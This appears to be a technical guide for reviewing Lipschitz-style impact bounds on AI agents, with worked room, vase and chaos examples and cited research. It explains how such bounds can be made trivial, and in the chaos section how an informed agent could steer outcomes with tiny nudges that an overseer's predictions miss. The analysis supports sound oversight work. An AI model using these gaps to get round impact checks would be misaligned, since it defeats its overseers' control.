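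Relative reachability meets the condition because it is an average of numbers between 0 and 1. Krakovna and colleagues place it and attainable utility in a family of measures that are weighted sums of differences in value. If the weights add up to 1 and the values lie between 0 and 1, no measure in the family can exceed 1. Krakovna and colleagues also adjust for delayed effects, but this doesn't raise the limit because it replaces each value with a weighted average of values over time.

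The designer can't make this guarantee useful by lowering ε, because any ε below 1 permits only the baseline action and ε = 1 permits every action.

For agents that choose their plans at random, total variation replaces the same-or-different distance. If the outcome distance never exceeds 1, the Wasserstein distance between the outcomes is at most the total variation distance between the plans. This holds in any environment, so it also contains no information about the agent's particular environment. A cap on total variation still restricts the agent. With a cap of 0.01, the agent's plan can differ from the baseline in at most one run in a hundred. The protection comes from the cap, so a reviewer should ask how the designer enforces it.

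Other bounds depend on the environment and become trivial only at certain values. Metelli compares how often two policies visit each state, with later visits discounted. If the environment stays the same, the Wasserstein distance between these visits is at most

$$\frac{\gamma L_p}{1-\gamma L_p(1+L_\pi)}$$

times the average distance between the policies' choices of action, provided the denominator is positive. Here $L_p$ is the Lipschitz constant of the environment's transitions and $L_\pi$ that of the new policy.

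In the room example, suppose the distance between states is the number of features that differ, γ is 0.9, and the distance between two different actions is ten times their combined effort. Disclosure is then at distance 1 from doing nothing, and $L_p$ is 1. Suppose also that the baseline does nothing and the new policy discloses the record with probability 0.01 at every step. This probability doesn't depend on the state, so $L_\pi$ is 0, the constant is 9, and the bound is 0.09 features. The true figure is about 0.083, so the bound is close. But D is 3, so the bound becomes trivial once the probability of disclosure reaches 1/3. If that probability may also shift by 0.1 whenever one feature of the room changes, the constant rises to 90 and the bound becomes trivial at a probability of 1/30.

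### Ask how the designer built the distance

Take any action distance $d_A$ and add the outcome distance to it:

$$d'_A(a,b) = d_A(a,b) + d_S\big(F(a),F(b)\big).$$

Suppose the designer adds the outcome distance to the action distance, so that $d'_A(a,b) = d_A(a,b) + d_S(F(a),F(b))$. Since $d_A$ is never negative, $d_S(F(a),F(b)) \le d'_A(a,b)$, so every system is 1-Lipschitz under $d'_A$. If the designer adds 100 times the outcome distance instead, the Lipschitz constant is at most 0.01.

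In the room example, adding the number of changed features to effort gives disclosure a distance of 1.1 and moving the box a distance of 2. L falls from 10 to about 0.9, but the room is no safer. To keep the agent within a limit on this new distance, its operator would have to know each action's outcome in advance, which the guarantee was supposed to make unnecessary.

A designer might make the bound trivial in a less obvious way by training a network on recordings of the agent to place actions with similar results close together, and then measuring the Lipschitz constant L on the same recordings. A reviewer should keep the learned distance fixed and measure L again on new runs, preferably with a different agent.

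If there is a proof, the reviewer can repeat it with a deliberately destructive environment. If L stays the same, the proof doesn't depend on the environment. Both the same-or-different distance and the added term fail this check. The bound on the pedestrian's path passes it, because a pedestrian who leaps aside at the slightest swerve has a larger Lipschitz constant, which raises the bound.

A 1959 theorem by Bessaga shows how much freedom a designer has in choosing a metric. A map is a *contraction* with constant c, where c is below 1, if it shrinks the distance between any two points to at most c times what it was. *A Converse to Banach's Fixed Point Theorem and its CLS Completeness* (Daskalakis, Tzamos and Zampetakis, 2017) states the theorem this way. If a map has exactly one fixed point however many times it is repeated, then for any c between 0 and 1 there is a metric that makes the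 map a contraction with constant c.

For example, suppose a factory goes from running to smouldering to burning to ash, and stays ash. We can set the distance from running to every other state at 1,000, from smouldering to both later states at 100, and from burning to ash at 10. Each step then brings any two different states closer by at least a factor of ten. Spacing these distances further apart could make it a factor of a million. The contraction correctly implies that every starting state ends as ash, but the designer chose the factor. As Daskalakis and colleagues point out, the new metric may be unrelated to the distance of interest, so we can't use it to work out how soon the process gets close to its end by that distance.

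### Change the units

If the designer counts changed features in thousands, L in the room drops from 10 to 0.01. L by itself therefore carries no information.

Krakovna and colleagues' penalty doesn't have this problem, because its weight β can be adjusted to cancel a change of unit. A designer who doubles the outcome distance can halve β and get the same behaviour. A bound has no β, so the designer has to fix a threshold in terms people can read, such as "at most one thing in the room is different". A reviewer should ask for the effort limit, which is this threshold divided by L, because it doesn't depend on the unit. If the distance counts single features, the threshold is 1 and L is 10, so the limit is 0.1. If it counts thousands of features, the threshold is 0.001 and L is 0.01, so the limit is again 0.1.

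A designer can also rescale the distance between states nonlinearly. If d is a metric, so is d/(1 + d), which ranks all pairs of states in the same order but never reaches 1. In the room example, this rescaling halves L to 5 but gives a weaker result. The effort limit for "at most one change" stays at 0.1, but the limit for "at most two changes" falls from 0.2 to 0.13.

A percentage of the largest possible distance doesn't depend on the unit, but it can still be hard to interpret. Relative reachability gets close to its maximum after a few vases break, so in a room with a hundred vases, a bound of 99% of the maximum permits six broken vases, and breaking any number from seven to a hundred falls within the last 1%.

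The unit of action matters too. Metelli's bound applied to the room only because the action distance was ten times the effort. If the distance is the effort itself, $L_p$ is 10, the denominator is negative, and the theorem gives no bound for the same policy in the same room.

### When a tailor-made metric is legitimate

Engineers routinely fit a metric to a system, and for good reasons, so these tests should not be taken to rule out the practice. *Contraction analysis*, for example, is used to prove that all of a system's possible paths converge, whatever their starting points. Lohmiller and Slotine write in *Higher-Order Nonlinear Contraction Analysis* that the method "relies on finding a suitable *metric*".

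Tsukamoto, Chung and Slotine (2021), in *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control*, give the main theorem. A system changes according to $\dot x = f(x,t)$. The engineer looks for a matrix M, which may depend on x and t, and measures the squared length of a tiny gap δx between two paths as $\delta x^\top M\,\delta x$. If

$$\dot M + M\frac{\partial f}{\partial x} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}^{\!\top} M \preceq -2\alpha M$$

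everywhere, for some positive α, then every such length shrinks at a rate of at least α, and all paths converge exponentially. The converse also holds: if all paths converge exponentially, a suitable M exists.

In an invented example, a plant has two temperatures. Deviations from the plan fade at a rate of 1 per hour, but each degree of deviation in the second temperature pushes the first up by 10 degrees per hour. If the first temperature starts on plan and the second starts 1 degree off, the ordinary distance from the plan grows from 1 degree to 3.7 degrees after an hour, so the plant isn't a contraction in ordinary distance. If the engineer multiplies the second temperature's deviation by 10 when computing the distance, the distance falls from 10 to 5.2 over the same hour. In this metric, every deviation shrinks at a rate of at least 0.5 per hour, which proves that the deviations die out.

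The engineer can then report that any two runs of the plant end up at the same temperatures without mentioning the metric, which was a tool for the proof. But the claim that "the world stays within 0.3 of the baseline" has no meaning until someone specifies the metric.

Not every system has such a metric. No metric makes the eight-state room a contraction, because a broken vase stays broken.

### Smaller constants for neural networks

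Engineers also tailor distances to verify neural networks that control machines. In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) want to prove that, with probability at least ρ, a controlled system with random noise reaches a target without first entering an unsafe state.

The proof uses a *certificate*, a function V that is never negative. V is at most 1 in every starting state and at least 1/(1 − ρ) in every unsafe state. It also falls on average by at least a fixed amount per step until the system reaches the target or V reaches 1/(1 − ρ). If ρ is 99%, V would have to climb from at most 1 to at least 100 before the system could become unsafe. Because V is nonnegative and falls on average, the probability of this is at most 1%. Otherwise the system reaches the target, since V can't keep falling forever.

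A second neural network represents V. A computer can't check the conditions in every state, so it checks a grid of points and uses Lipschitz constants to cover the states between them. Larger constants require a finer grid, which takes longer to check. For a ρ of 99.9999%, V has to differ by at least 999,999 between starting and unsafe states, so its Lipschitz constant must be very large.

Badings and colleagues therefore train the network to represent the logarithm of V, which only has to differ by 13.8. This lowers the smallest possible Lipschitz constant by a factor of about 72,000, but the probability they prove is the same.

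They also compute tighter constants using *weighted norms*. The usual method bounds how much each layer of a network can amplify a change and multiplies the results. This overestimates the total when a layer strongly amplifies a signal that later layers barely pass on. Weighted norms weight each neuron's signal by how much the later layers can amplify it. In their small example, this lowers the bound for one network from 10 to 6. A further technique treats half of each neuron's response as linear and, for that half, multiplies the layers together before measuring how much they amplify a change. This lowers the bound to 4, which is exact because for some inputs the output does change by 4 per unit of change in the input.

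The next table gives the highest probability that each version verified in at least eight of ten runs, and the average time it took. Each run was limited to 30 minutes. "Tighter constants" means weighted norms together with the further technique.

| Simulated task | Neither change | Tighter constants only | Logarithm only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 99.9% (699 s) | 99.99% (545 s) | 99.9999% (51 s) | 99.9999% (42 s) |
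| Linear system, harder layout | none | none | 99% (668 s) | 99.9999% (175 s) |
| Pendulum | 80% (721 s) | 90% (191 s) | 99.9999% (218 s) | 99.9999% (137 s) |
| Collision avoidance | 80% (252 s) | 99% (391 s) | 99.9999% (227 s) | 99.9999% (137 s) |

The logarithm accounts for most of the gain in probability. Once it was used, tighter constants mainly saved time on three tasks, but on the harder layout the logarithm alone was not enough. Computing a tighter constant took 0.2 seconds, while a competing program took 0.5 seconds to produce its first answer, which was 40% larger on average.

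These tasks have only two state variables each. In a preliminary test with four, the method verified probabilities up to 99.99% within 90 minutes, but in only five of ten runs. The method is far from handling a world state with thousands of features.

### Translating back

A designer can also use a tailored metric to prove an impact bound, but then has to translate the result into distances people can read. Write $d^*$ for the tailored distances. Suppose that the tailored outcome distance is always at least m times the readable one, and the tailored action distance at most M times the readable one. Then a constant of $L^*$ in the tailored distances gives

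$$d_S \le \frac{M}{m}\, L^* \, d_A.$$

Badings and colleagues' weighted norms need no correction, because both conversion constants are 1. Every weight on the network's output is 1 and no input weight is above 1, so the weighted distance between two inputs never exceeds the ordinary distance.

In the plant, the correction is a factor of 10. Tsukamoto and colleagues prove that if something pushes a contracting system by at most $\bar d$ per unit of time, its path stays within

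$$\frac{\bar d}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\overline m}{\underline m}}$$

of the undisturbed path from the same start. Here $\underline m$ and $\overline m$ are bounds on the smallest and largest eigenvalues of M, which limit how much M can shrink or stretch a squared length. In the plant, they are 1 and 100, and α is 0.5. An agent that pushes the temperatures by at most 0.1 degrees per hour therefore keeps the plant within 2 degrees of where it would otherwise have been. This is an impact bound in ordinary degrees. Without the square root, the result would be 0.2 degrees, which is false, because a steady push of 0.1 on the second temperature eventually moves the first by a whole degree.

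The tailored metric is worth using here even after the correction. In ordinary distance, the same method allows gaps to grow exponentially at a rate of 4 per hour, so after ten hours its bound is about 10¹⁷ times the initial gap. With the tailored metric, the bound is 10 × e⁻⁵, or about 0.07 times the initial gap, because the conversion factor of 10 applies only once instead of compounding every hour as the growth does.

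In the room example, by contrast, translating the bound back into changed features cancels the gain. Suppose the designer gives the record a weight of 0.1 in the outcome distance and leaves the other weights at 1. L drops from 10 to 1, since disclosure now changes the world by a distance of 0.1 for 0.1 units of effort. But m is 0.1, so the constant measured in changed features is still 1/0.1 = 10. If the record's weight were 0, m would also be 0, and the bound could not be translated into changed features.

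Tailoring the action distance instead gives the same result if the operator limits effort. If disclosure is at distance 1 from doing nothing, L is 1 but M is 10, so the constant per unit of effort is still 10. But an operator who limits the number of messages the agent sends is already using the tailored distance, so no conversion is needed.

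## Checking that the bound can be satisfied

A bound can also fail in the opposite way, by requiring a constant that no useful agent can meet. This usually happens because small differences in behaviour have too large an effect on the world. An outcome may change suddenly when an action crosses a threshold, or a tiny difference may grow over time. Designers can repair the bound in both cases, but every repair weakens the guarantee.

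### Thresholds

Suppose a robot can push the vase with any force from 0 to 10 newtons, and the vase breaks at 5 newtons or more. If the baseline is no push, L = 1/5 is still enough. But suppose the baseline is a human operator who slides the vase along a shelf with a force of 4.99 newtons. A robot that pushes with 5 newtons is at action distance 0.01 and outcome distance 1 from that baseline, so L must be at least 100. If the designer doesn't know which force the operator will use, the bound has to hold for every pair of forces, and no finite L is enough.

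Suppose some L worked for every pair. If we divide the range of forces into steps shorter than 1/L, two forces one step apart have outcomes at a distance below 1. Intact and broken are at distance 1, so the two outcomes must be the same. The outcome therefore never changes between 0 and 10 newtons, which means either every push in that range breaks the vase or none does.

This is a case of a general theorem. Every Lipschitz function is continuous, and a continuous map from a connected set is constant if the possible outcomes all lie at least some fixed distance apart. (A set is connected if it is not the union of two non-empty open subsets that share no points.) If the map had more than one value, the actions leading to one outcome and the actions leading to all the others would be two such subsets. The problem therefore arises for any continuous range of actions, such as angles or doses,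 if the designer describes outcomes as a list of separate possibilities.

A digital controller offers only certain forces, spaced h apart, so a finite L exists. But some two neighbouring forces lead to outcomes that differ in at least one feature, so L is at least 1/h. With steps of 0.01 newtons, L is at least 100 features per newton. The room has only three features, so the bound rules out nothing once two forces differ by 0.03 newtons. A more precise motor weakens the bound further, because with steps of 0.001 newtons L is at least 1,000.

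Leaving a gap in the permitted actions works better. If the controller refuses every force between 4 and 6 newtons, the closest permitted forces on either side of the threshold are 2 newtons apart, and L is 1/2. The designer needs to know only roughly where the threshold is.

### Buridan's principle

In *Buridan's Principle*, Lamport (1984) uses the same mathematics in the other direction. He assumes that a physical system's state at any fixed later time depends continuously on its starting state. The title refers to an old story about an ass that stands halfway between two bales of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer either. In Lamport's version, an ass that starts at a bale stays there. By continuity, for any length of time, there is a starting position between the bales from which the ass will not have reached either one. He concludes that no mechanism can always make a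 discrete decision based on a continuous input within a bounded time.

For the vase, this means that at any fixed time after the push, some forces leave it teetering, neither safely upright nor broken. The designer could add these states to the description and give a teetering vase a value between 0 and 1. A finite L may then exist, but the outcome can't rise from 0 to 1 over less than 1/L newtons. With L = 2, forces across a range of at least half a newton would have to leave the vase teetering. This might be true just after the push, but not for long. Lamport reports that the probability that a well-designed electronic circuit still hasn't settled at time t falls exponentially with t. If the range of forces that leave the vase teetering narrows in the same way, L has to grow exponentially with t.

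Lamport also argues that a popular solution, adding a rule for difficult cases, doesn't work. A driver at a railway crossing who stops whenever he can't decide whether he has time to cross must still decide whether he can decide. A controller must likewise determine whether a force lies in the gap between 4 and 6 newtons. It can do this reliably if it receives its commands as stored numbers. Lamport explains that computers usually avoid the problem because the voltages that represent 0 and 1 lie in two separate ranges, and the computer doesn't read a value while it is changing. If the controller reads a continuous signal from a sensor instead, it will occasionally take too long to decide.

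### Adding noise

Random noise in the motor can also make L finite. Suppose the applied force is the commanded force plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. For two commands a and b, the applied forces follow bell curves of the same shape whose centres are |a − b| apart. The total variation distance between them is

$$TV = 2\Phi\Big(\frac{|a-b|}{2\sigma}\Big) - 1 \le \frac{|a-b|}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.4\,\frac{|a-b|}{\sigma},$$

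where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The inequality holds because the slope of Φ is never more than 1/√(2π). The outcome depends on the command only through the applied force, so the two distributions of outcomes are at least as close as the two distributions of force. For the vase, L is therefore at most about 0.4/σ, wherever the threshold is.

Maran and colleagues prove a more general result. Suppose a quantity always lies between −M and M, and shifting the noise by one unit changes the noise's distribution by at most ℓ in total variation. Then the average of the quantity over the noise is Lipschitz with constant 2ℓM, however irregular the quantity itself is.

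The next table shows the cost for a vase that breaks at 5 newtons.

| σ (newtons) | L from the formula | Chance of breakage at a command of 0 | Chance of breakage at a command of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 4 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | almost 0 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.00003% | 15.9% |
| 2.5 | 0.16 | 2.3% | 34.5% |

Without noise, a robot that pushes with 4 newtons never breaks the vase. With σ = 0.5, it breaks the vase about once in 43 pushes. At σ = 2.5, even the baseline robot, which tries to do nothing, breaks the vase 2.3% of the time. The guarantee doesn't cover this damage because it bounds only the difference from the baseline. Maran and colleagues describe the same tradeoff in imitation learning, where noise gives stronger guarantees "at the price of a bias", because the imitator has to match a noisy expert.

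Even a small increase in the probability of breakage adds expected harm. With σ = 0.5, a command that differs from the baseline by 0.1 newtons can raise the chance of crossing the threshold by 0.08. This adds 0.16 to the expected harm for the vase. If the robot's finger rests on the key that sends the private record, it adds 4, which is twice the harm of a broken vase. In any single run, the robot still either sends the record or doesn't. Lamport likewise argues that noise stops anyone from deliberately balancing the ass between the bales, but doesn't stop the ass from starving by accident.

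Noise also has to be large to give a small L. *Coarse-Grained Smoothness for Reinforcement Learning in Metric Spaces* (Gottesman, Asadi and colleagues, 2023) simulates a swimmer who earns a reward for reaching the end of a river against the current. The value of a position drops suddenly wherever the trip takes one more step. Noise with a standard deviation of 3% of the swimmer's largest action replaced these jumps with very steep slopes. *On the continuity and smoothness of the value function in reinforcement learning* (2024) proves that slightly disturbing a system can make its value function differentiable, but a differentiable function can still have a very large Lipschitz constant.

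### Differences that grow with time

Even without thresholds, L can become too large if the bound has to cover many steps. If one step multiplies the distance between two states by at most K, then t steps multiply it by at most K^t. An agent that acts repeatedly also adds new differences during those steps.

Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, prove a bound for this kind of accumulation in learned models. Suppose that for every state and action, the model's next-state distribution is within Wasserstein distance Δ of the true one. If both follow the same sequence of actions, the error after n steps is at most

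$$\Delta\,(1 + K + K^2 + \dots + K^{n-1}),$$

where K is the smaller of the model's and the environment's Lipschitz constants. The proof adds one step at a time. Each step multiplies the existing error by at most K and adds a new error of at most Δ.

The same proof works for comparing the world under the agent with the world under the baseline. Suppose that in every state, the agent's behaviour is within ε of the baseline's, and that this difference puts their outcomes at most L₁ε apart after one step. After n steps, the distance between the outcomes is at most L₁ε times the sum in brackets. K can be the constant of either world, so the bound stays finite as n grows if the world under the baseline has a constant below 1, even if the world under the agent does not.

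| K | Sum after 10 steps | Sum after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 1.1 | 15.9 | about 138,000 |
| 2 | 1,023 | about 10³⁰ |

In the eight-state room, K is 1, so the bound grows in proportion to the number of steps, which is manageable if the agent's job is short. But if K is even slightly above 1, a bound over a hundred steps is useless.

Asadi and colleagues show that the bound is tight for deterministic linear systems, so a better general proof can't improve it. In other environments, it can be far too loose. They describe a gridworld with two neighbouring squares, one below an obstacle and the other below an open square. If the agent tries to move up from each, the obstacle blocks only one of the moves, and the distance between the two positions doubles from 1 to 2. K is therefore 2, and after ten steps the bound allows a distance of 1,024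 squares on a grid only a few squares wide. The actual distance can't double again without another obstacle in the right place.

### Chaos and the doubling map

In a chaotic system, small differences keep growing until they are as large as the system allows. A simple example is the doubling map. The state is a point on a circle of circumference 1, given by a number x from 0 up to but not including 1. Each step doubles x and drops the whole-number part, so 0.3 goes to 0.6, then to 0.2, then to 0.4. We measure distance the shorter way around the circle, so it is never more than 0.5.

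Suppose an agent nudges the point by one millionth and then leaves it alone. The difference doubles at every step, and after 19 steps the point is 0.48 away from where it would have been. L must therefore be at least 476,000 for the bound to hold over 19 steps. With L that large, the bound rules out no outcome for any nudge noticeably bigger than a millionth.

Now suppose the agent knows only that the point lies somewhere in an arc of width 2⁻¹⁰, about a thousandth of the circle, with every position in the arc equally likely. Each step doubles the width of the arc, so after ten steps it covers the whole circle exactly once, and every position on the circle is equally likely. Any other arc of the same width leads to the same result. If the agent moves the point from near 0.2 to near 0.5, its predictions with and without the move are 0.3 apart at first, but identical for the tenth step.

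A designer must therefore choose between two kinds of outcome distance. A distance between states compares what happened with what would have happened from the same starting point. A distance between predictions compares two probability distributions, which may be the same even if the action changed every individual outcome. After 19 steps, the agent can be certain that its nudge moved the point nearly halfway round the circle, but knowing about the nudge doesn't help it predict where the point is.

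### Which effects should count

Because weather is chaotic, every action has a very large impact under the atom distance. Arbital warns that such an impact measure would be permissive. If waving a hand already changes the position of every air molecule as much as possible, an agent gets no extra penalty for causing a hurricane on purpose. A Lipschitz bound has the same problem, because an L large enough to allow a wave of the hand also allows the hurricane.

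Armstrong and Levinstein reply that only effects someone could have predicted should count. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on the day of a very close election. His vote decides the result, and he would have voted differently if he had eaten biscuits instead of apricots. They argue that the breakfast was low-impact, since many minor things could have swung such a close election. Naiff and Goel agree that impact should mean predictable impact. They point out that even lifting a finger could affect the weather, delay a conception by seconds and so change who is born.

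Distances between predictions make this idea precise. Under these distances, an accidental nudge in the doubling map is harmless. If an agent knows the position only to within a thousandth, a nudge of a millionth never changes its predictions by more than about 0.0005.

A distance based on predictions can count harm even when nobody knows who will suffer, but this depends on how the predictions are combined. Suppose an agent releases a poison that will kill one person in a town of a thousand, and nobody can predict which one. A distance between whole distributions counts this harm, because the prediction changes from no deaths to exactly one. A weighted sum also works, since a thousand people each have a 0.001 higher chance of dying, and these chances add up to 1. But if the designer looks only at the largest change in any one person's chance of dying, the distance is just 0.001, and the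 agent could do serious harm as long as it didn't know who would suffer.

Deciding whose predictions to use is harder. In the doubling map, an agent that knows the position to within a billionth can predict the effect of its nudge, because the arc of positions it considers possible still covers only a small part of the circle after 19 steps. The nudge's impact is 0.48 when measured with the agent's predictions, but 0 when measured with those of an overseer who knows the position only to within a thousandth.

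### Steering chaos with tiny pushes

An agent with good information can use a system's sensitivity to small changes to control it. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, show that small, well-timed adjustments can make a chaotic system settle into any of a large number of regular cycles. *The control of chaos*, a review, also covers "targeting", the problem of bringing a system close to a chosen state. In *Using the sensitive dependence of chaos (the ‘‘butterfly effect’’) to direct trajectories*, Shinbrot, Ditto and colleagues (1992) report the first experiment to use the butterfly effect itself for control. They could rapidly direct the system from any starting state to any accessible state.

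The doubling map shows why this takes so little effort. Suppose an agent knows x exactly and wants the point to be at some target 20 steps from now. It calculates where the point would end up without a nudge, then divides the distance from there to the target by 2²⁰ to get the size of the nudge it needs. That distance is at most 0.5, so the nudge is always less than half a millionth.

So the huge L that chaos requires can fairly describe what an informed agent can do. Only an extremely strict limit on the size of the agent's pushes would prevent it from choosing the outcome.

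Distances between predictions can at least distinguish deliberate steering from accidental effects. An overseer who knows nothing about x predicts that the point is equally likely to be anywhere on the circle, and a fixed nudge doesn't change this. But if the overseer knows that the agent will choose its nudge to reach a particular target, the overseer predicts that the point will be at that target. The Wasserstein distance between this prediction and the uniform one is 0.25, the average distance from the target to a point on the circle. Armstrong and Levinstein similarly suggest that an AI's difficulty with chaotic predictions would help to separate inadvertent effects from deliberate ones.

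The constant is still very large. The agent achieves an outcome distance of 0.25 with nudges of less than half a millionth, so L must be at least 500,000. The overseer's prediction must also account for what the agent knows. If the overseer models the nudges as random motor errors, the predicted impact is 0.

Steering requires precise information. To land within 0.01 of its target after 20 steps, the agent must know the starting position to about one part in a hundred million. If it can measure and correct at every step, measurements accurate to only 0.001 are enough to hold the point near a chosen cycle with nudges of about 0.003. Nobody has information this precise about the whole atmosphere, so we shouldn't conclude that an AI could easily steer hurricanes. But a designer can't assume that small inputs are harmless in a system that the agent measures closely.

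### Repairs and their price

One repair is to use a local constant, which covers only some actions or states. For every pair of forces below 5 newtons, L = 0 works for the vase, since none of them breaks it. This guarantee is strong but holds only inside that region, so the designer has to know where the region ends. If the vase is leaning over the edge of the shelf, the safe region may be much smaller. A local constant doesn't help with the doubling map, where differences grow from every starting point.

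A limited horizon makes the bound easier to satisfy. Over five steps, the doubling map's constant is 32, so a nudge of 0.001 changes the state by at most 0.032. But the guarantee doesn't cover anything after those steps. In the room, an agent could start a device that breaks the vase after ten steps, and a five-step bound would not restrict that action. The horizon should therefore be longer than any delay the agent can arrange, which is hard to ensure outside a closed system.

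Additive slack permits a fixed amount of change whatever the action distance:

$$d_S\big(F(a), F(a_0)\big) \le L\,d_A(a,a_0) + c.$$

With slack c = 1, the vase example satisfies the bound for L = 0, because a push breaks at most one vase. But the same slack lets the agent disclose the record, which changes one feature. Slack makes sense only if every change of size c is tolerable. If the designer uses stepwise inaction as the baseline, the agent gets the slack again at each step, so a hundred small actions can change a hundred features.

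Gottesman and colleagues propose *coarse-grained smoothness*, which ignores jumps and steep slopes over short distances. They apply it to value functions, but the definition works equally well for outcomes:

$$L_\alpha = \sup\left\{\frac{d_S(F(a),F(b))}{d_A(a,b)} : d_A(a,b) \ge \alpha\right\}.$$

The designer chooses a scale α, and L_α is the Lipschitz constant computed only over pairs of actions at least α apart. L_α is finite for every α above 0 if distances between outcomes have an upper limit. As α shrinks towards 0, L_α rises towards the ordinary Lipschitz constant.

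Suppose a shelf holds a hundred vases that break at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 newtons and so on up to 10. The ordinary L is infinite because there are a hundred thresholds, but a designer would like to say that a push breaks about ten vases per newton. With α = 1, L_α is 11 rather than 10 because a range of forces just over 1 newton wide can include eleven thresholds.

The price is a loose bound at short range. Gottesman and colleagues derive a bound for a real-valued function f at two points less than α apart by going out to a third point, at least α from both, and coming back. This gives

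$$|f(a) - f(b)| \le L_\alpha\big(d_A(a,b) + 2\alpha\big).$$

If f is the number of broken vases, this bound allows the numbers broken by two almost equal forces to differ by up to 22, although the real difference is never more than 1. Additive slack does better on this shelf, since L = 10 and c = 1 cover every pair of forces. Coarse-grained smoothness is more useful when the designer knows the scale of the irregularities but not the size of each jump. The designer can also combine several values of α and use whichever gives the tightest bound for each pair.

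In the river example, Gottesman and colleagues ran a learning algorithm that takes an assumed Lipschitz constant as input. The true constant was infinite, but the algorithm earned the most reward over 50 episodes when the input was about 1, close to the overall slope. With much larger values, it spent too long exploring. This is good evidence that the coarse constant is useful for learning, but an impact guarantee must also cover jumps that a learner can ignore.

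A last option is to raise the distance on the right-hand side to a power, which makes the bound *Hölder continuous*. Maran and colleagues prove that this always works for value functions when rewards, transitions and the policy are Lipschitz, even if differences grow too fast for a Lipschitz bound. It also works for impact if we discount later steps. For the doubling map with γ = 0.9, the total discounted distance is at most a constant times the nudge raised to the power 0.1, because 0.9 × 2^0.1 is below 1. But with this exponent, the agent must make its nudge 1,024 times smaller to halve the bound. A Hölder bound doesn't work for thresholds, since a Hölder continuous function can't jump either.

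### Evidence for a value of L

Suppose a designer claims that L is 2 features per newton. A reviewer can run the robot with many pairs of forces and calculate the ratio of outcome distance to action distance for each pair. A single ratio above 2 disproves the claim. But if every ratio is below 2, the largest is still only a lower bound on L, and the true constant may be much larger than 2 because the sample may not include the worst pair.

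Taking more samples can reveal a threshold. For the single vase, forces 0.5 newtons apart give a largest ratio of 2, while forces 0.01 newtons apart give 100. When the estimate of L keeps rising like this as the samples get closer together, it is a sign of a threshold. An estimate that levels off is some evidence that L is finite, but not proof, because, as Lamport points out, no experiment with finite precision can demonstrate continuity.

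In *Anytime Guarantees for Reachability in Uncountable Markov Decision Processes*, Grover, Křetínský and colleagues (2020) construct an example in which the probability of reaching a target rises and falls in a regular wave as the starting state changes. For any finite set of samples, they can choose the width of the wave so that every sample lands on a peak, where the probability is 1. An observer would see a constant function, although the probability is much lower between the samples. An observer who knew the Lipschitz constant could rule this out by sampling closely enough. With L = 2 and samples 0.1 apart, for example, every point is within 0.05 of a sample, so its probability is within 0.1 of the probability at that sample.

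Grover and colleagues' algorithm computes guaranteed bounds on the probability of reaching a target, and it requires the Lipschitz constant L as an input. They say that L has to come from knowledge of the domain or from a method tailored to the system. So we can't get L from sampling, though once L is known, sampling can give precise conclusions about the system.

For software agents, random sampling is even less informative. If a tester tries 10,000 random commands and none discloses the record, we can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.03% of commands do. But L depends on the worst command, however rare it is, and an agent whose goal is to disclose the record won't choose commands at random. Testers should therefore search deliberately for small actions with large effects. This still gives only a lower bound on L, but a more useful one than random sampling gives.

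The coarse-grained constant is easier to bound from data. Gottesman and colleagues prove an upper bound on L_α from sampled values, if the designer knows how much the function can change between neighbouring points. Suppose we know that, on the shelf of a hundred vases, changing the force by up to 0.1 newtons never changes the number of broken vases by more than one. By testing every 0.2 newtons, we can then prove that L_α for α = 1 is at most 14, not far above the true value of 11.

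This check depends heavily on the assumption about neighbouring points. If a hidden wire pulls down the whole shelf at exactly 3.14159 newtons, the assumption is false, and we may not detect that from the samples. For value functions, Gottesman and colleagues derive the assumption from the agent's ability to move between nearby states within a few steps. We can't use the same argument for irreversible damage, because the agent can't get from a broken vase to an intact one.

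To prove an upper bound on the ordinary Lipschitz constant L, a designer needs a known model or an assumed constant. With a known model, they can multiply the Lipschitz constants of its parts to get a bound, and weighted norms can tighten that bound for a neural network. This proof covers only the model, so the designer still has to justify applying the bound to the real world.

The theorem of Asadi, Misra and Littman gives one way to do this. If the model is off by at most Δ at each step, the real distance between the agent's outcome and the baseline's is at most the distance in the model plus the accumulated error for each of the two outcomes. With Δ = 0.01 features, K = 1 and ten steps, this adds 0.2 features, which is acceptable in the room. With K = 2, it adds about 20, but the room has only three features. The theorem lets the designer use the model's own K, which they can calculate.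 But Δ has to hold for every state and action, so testing the model on a finite sample can't establish it either.

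## Checking that the distance registers harm

A bound can pass both of the previous checks and still let the agent do serious damage. In the room, a bound that counts only the vase and the box does so, because it misses the disclosure. A bound protects the owner only if it also meets the harm condition, which is that for some finite K and all states s and t,

$$|h(s) - h(t)| \le K \, d_S(s,t).$$

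Together with the guarantee, this limits extra harm to K · L times the action distance. Earlier calculations of K used the owner's list of harms. Real designers don't have such a list, so they need to test the condition without one.

### One bad pair is enough

If even one pair of states is at distance 0 but differs in harm, no finite K works. If no such pair exists and the world has finitely many states, K can be set to the largest ratio of harm difference to distance among pairs at nonzero distance, which is finite.

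To show that no K exists, a reviewer only needs to know that one state is worse than the other, not how harmful either is. For example, a reviewer may not know whether disclosure is five or fifty times as bad as a broken vase, but still know that it is worse than no disclosure. To refute a claim that K is at most 20, the reviewer also needs to know roughly how large the harm is. As with L, no number of pairs that satisfy the condition proves that it holds for all pairs.

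A proof about L doesn't help with K. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) explains a similar separation for linear classifiers. The largest singular value of a classifier's matrix is the most the matrix can stretch any vector, which determines how strongly the classifier can react to a small change. The smallest singular value and the null space, the set of directions that the matrix shrinks to zero, determine what the classifier ignores. In general, the largest and smallest singular values are unrelated. The same applies to a weighted feature distance with weights of 1 for the vase, 1 for the box and 0 for the record. Its null space consists of changes to the record alone, so a proof that the distance stays small doesn't limit those changes.

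### Two tests from reward functions

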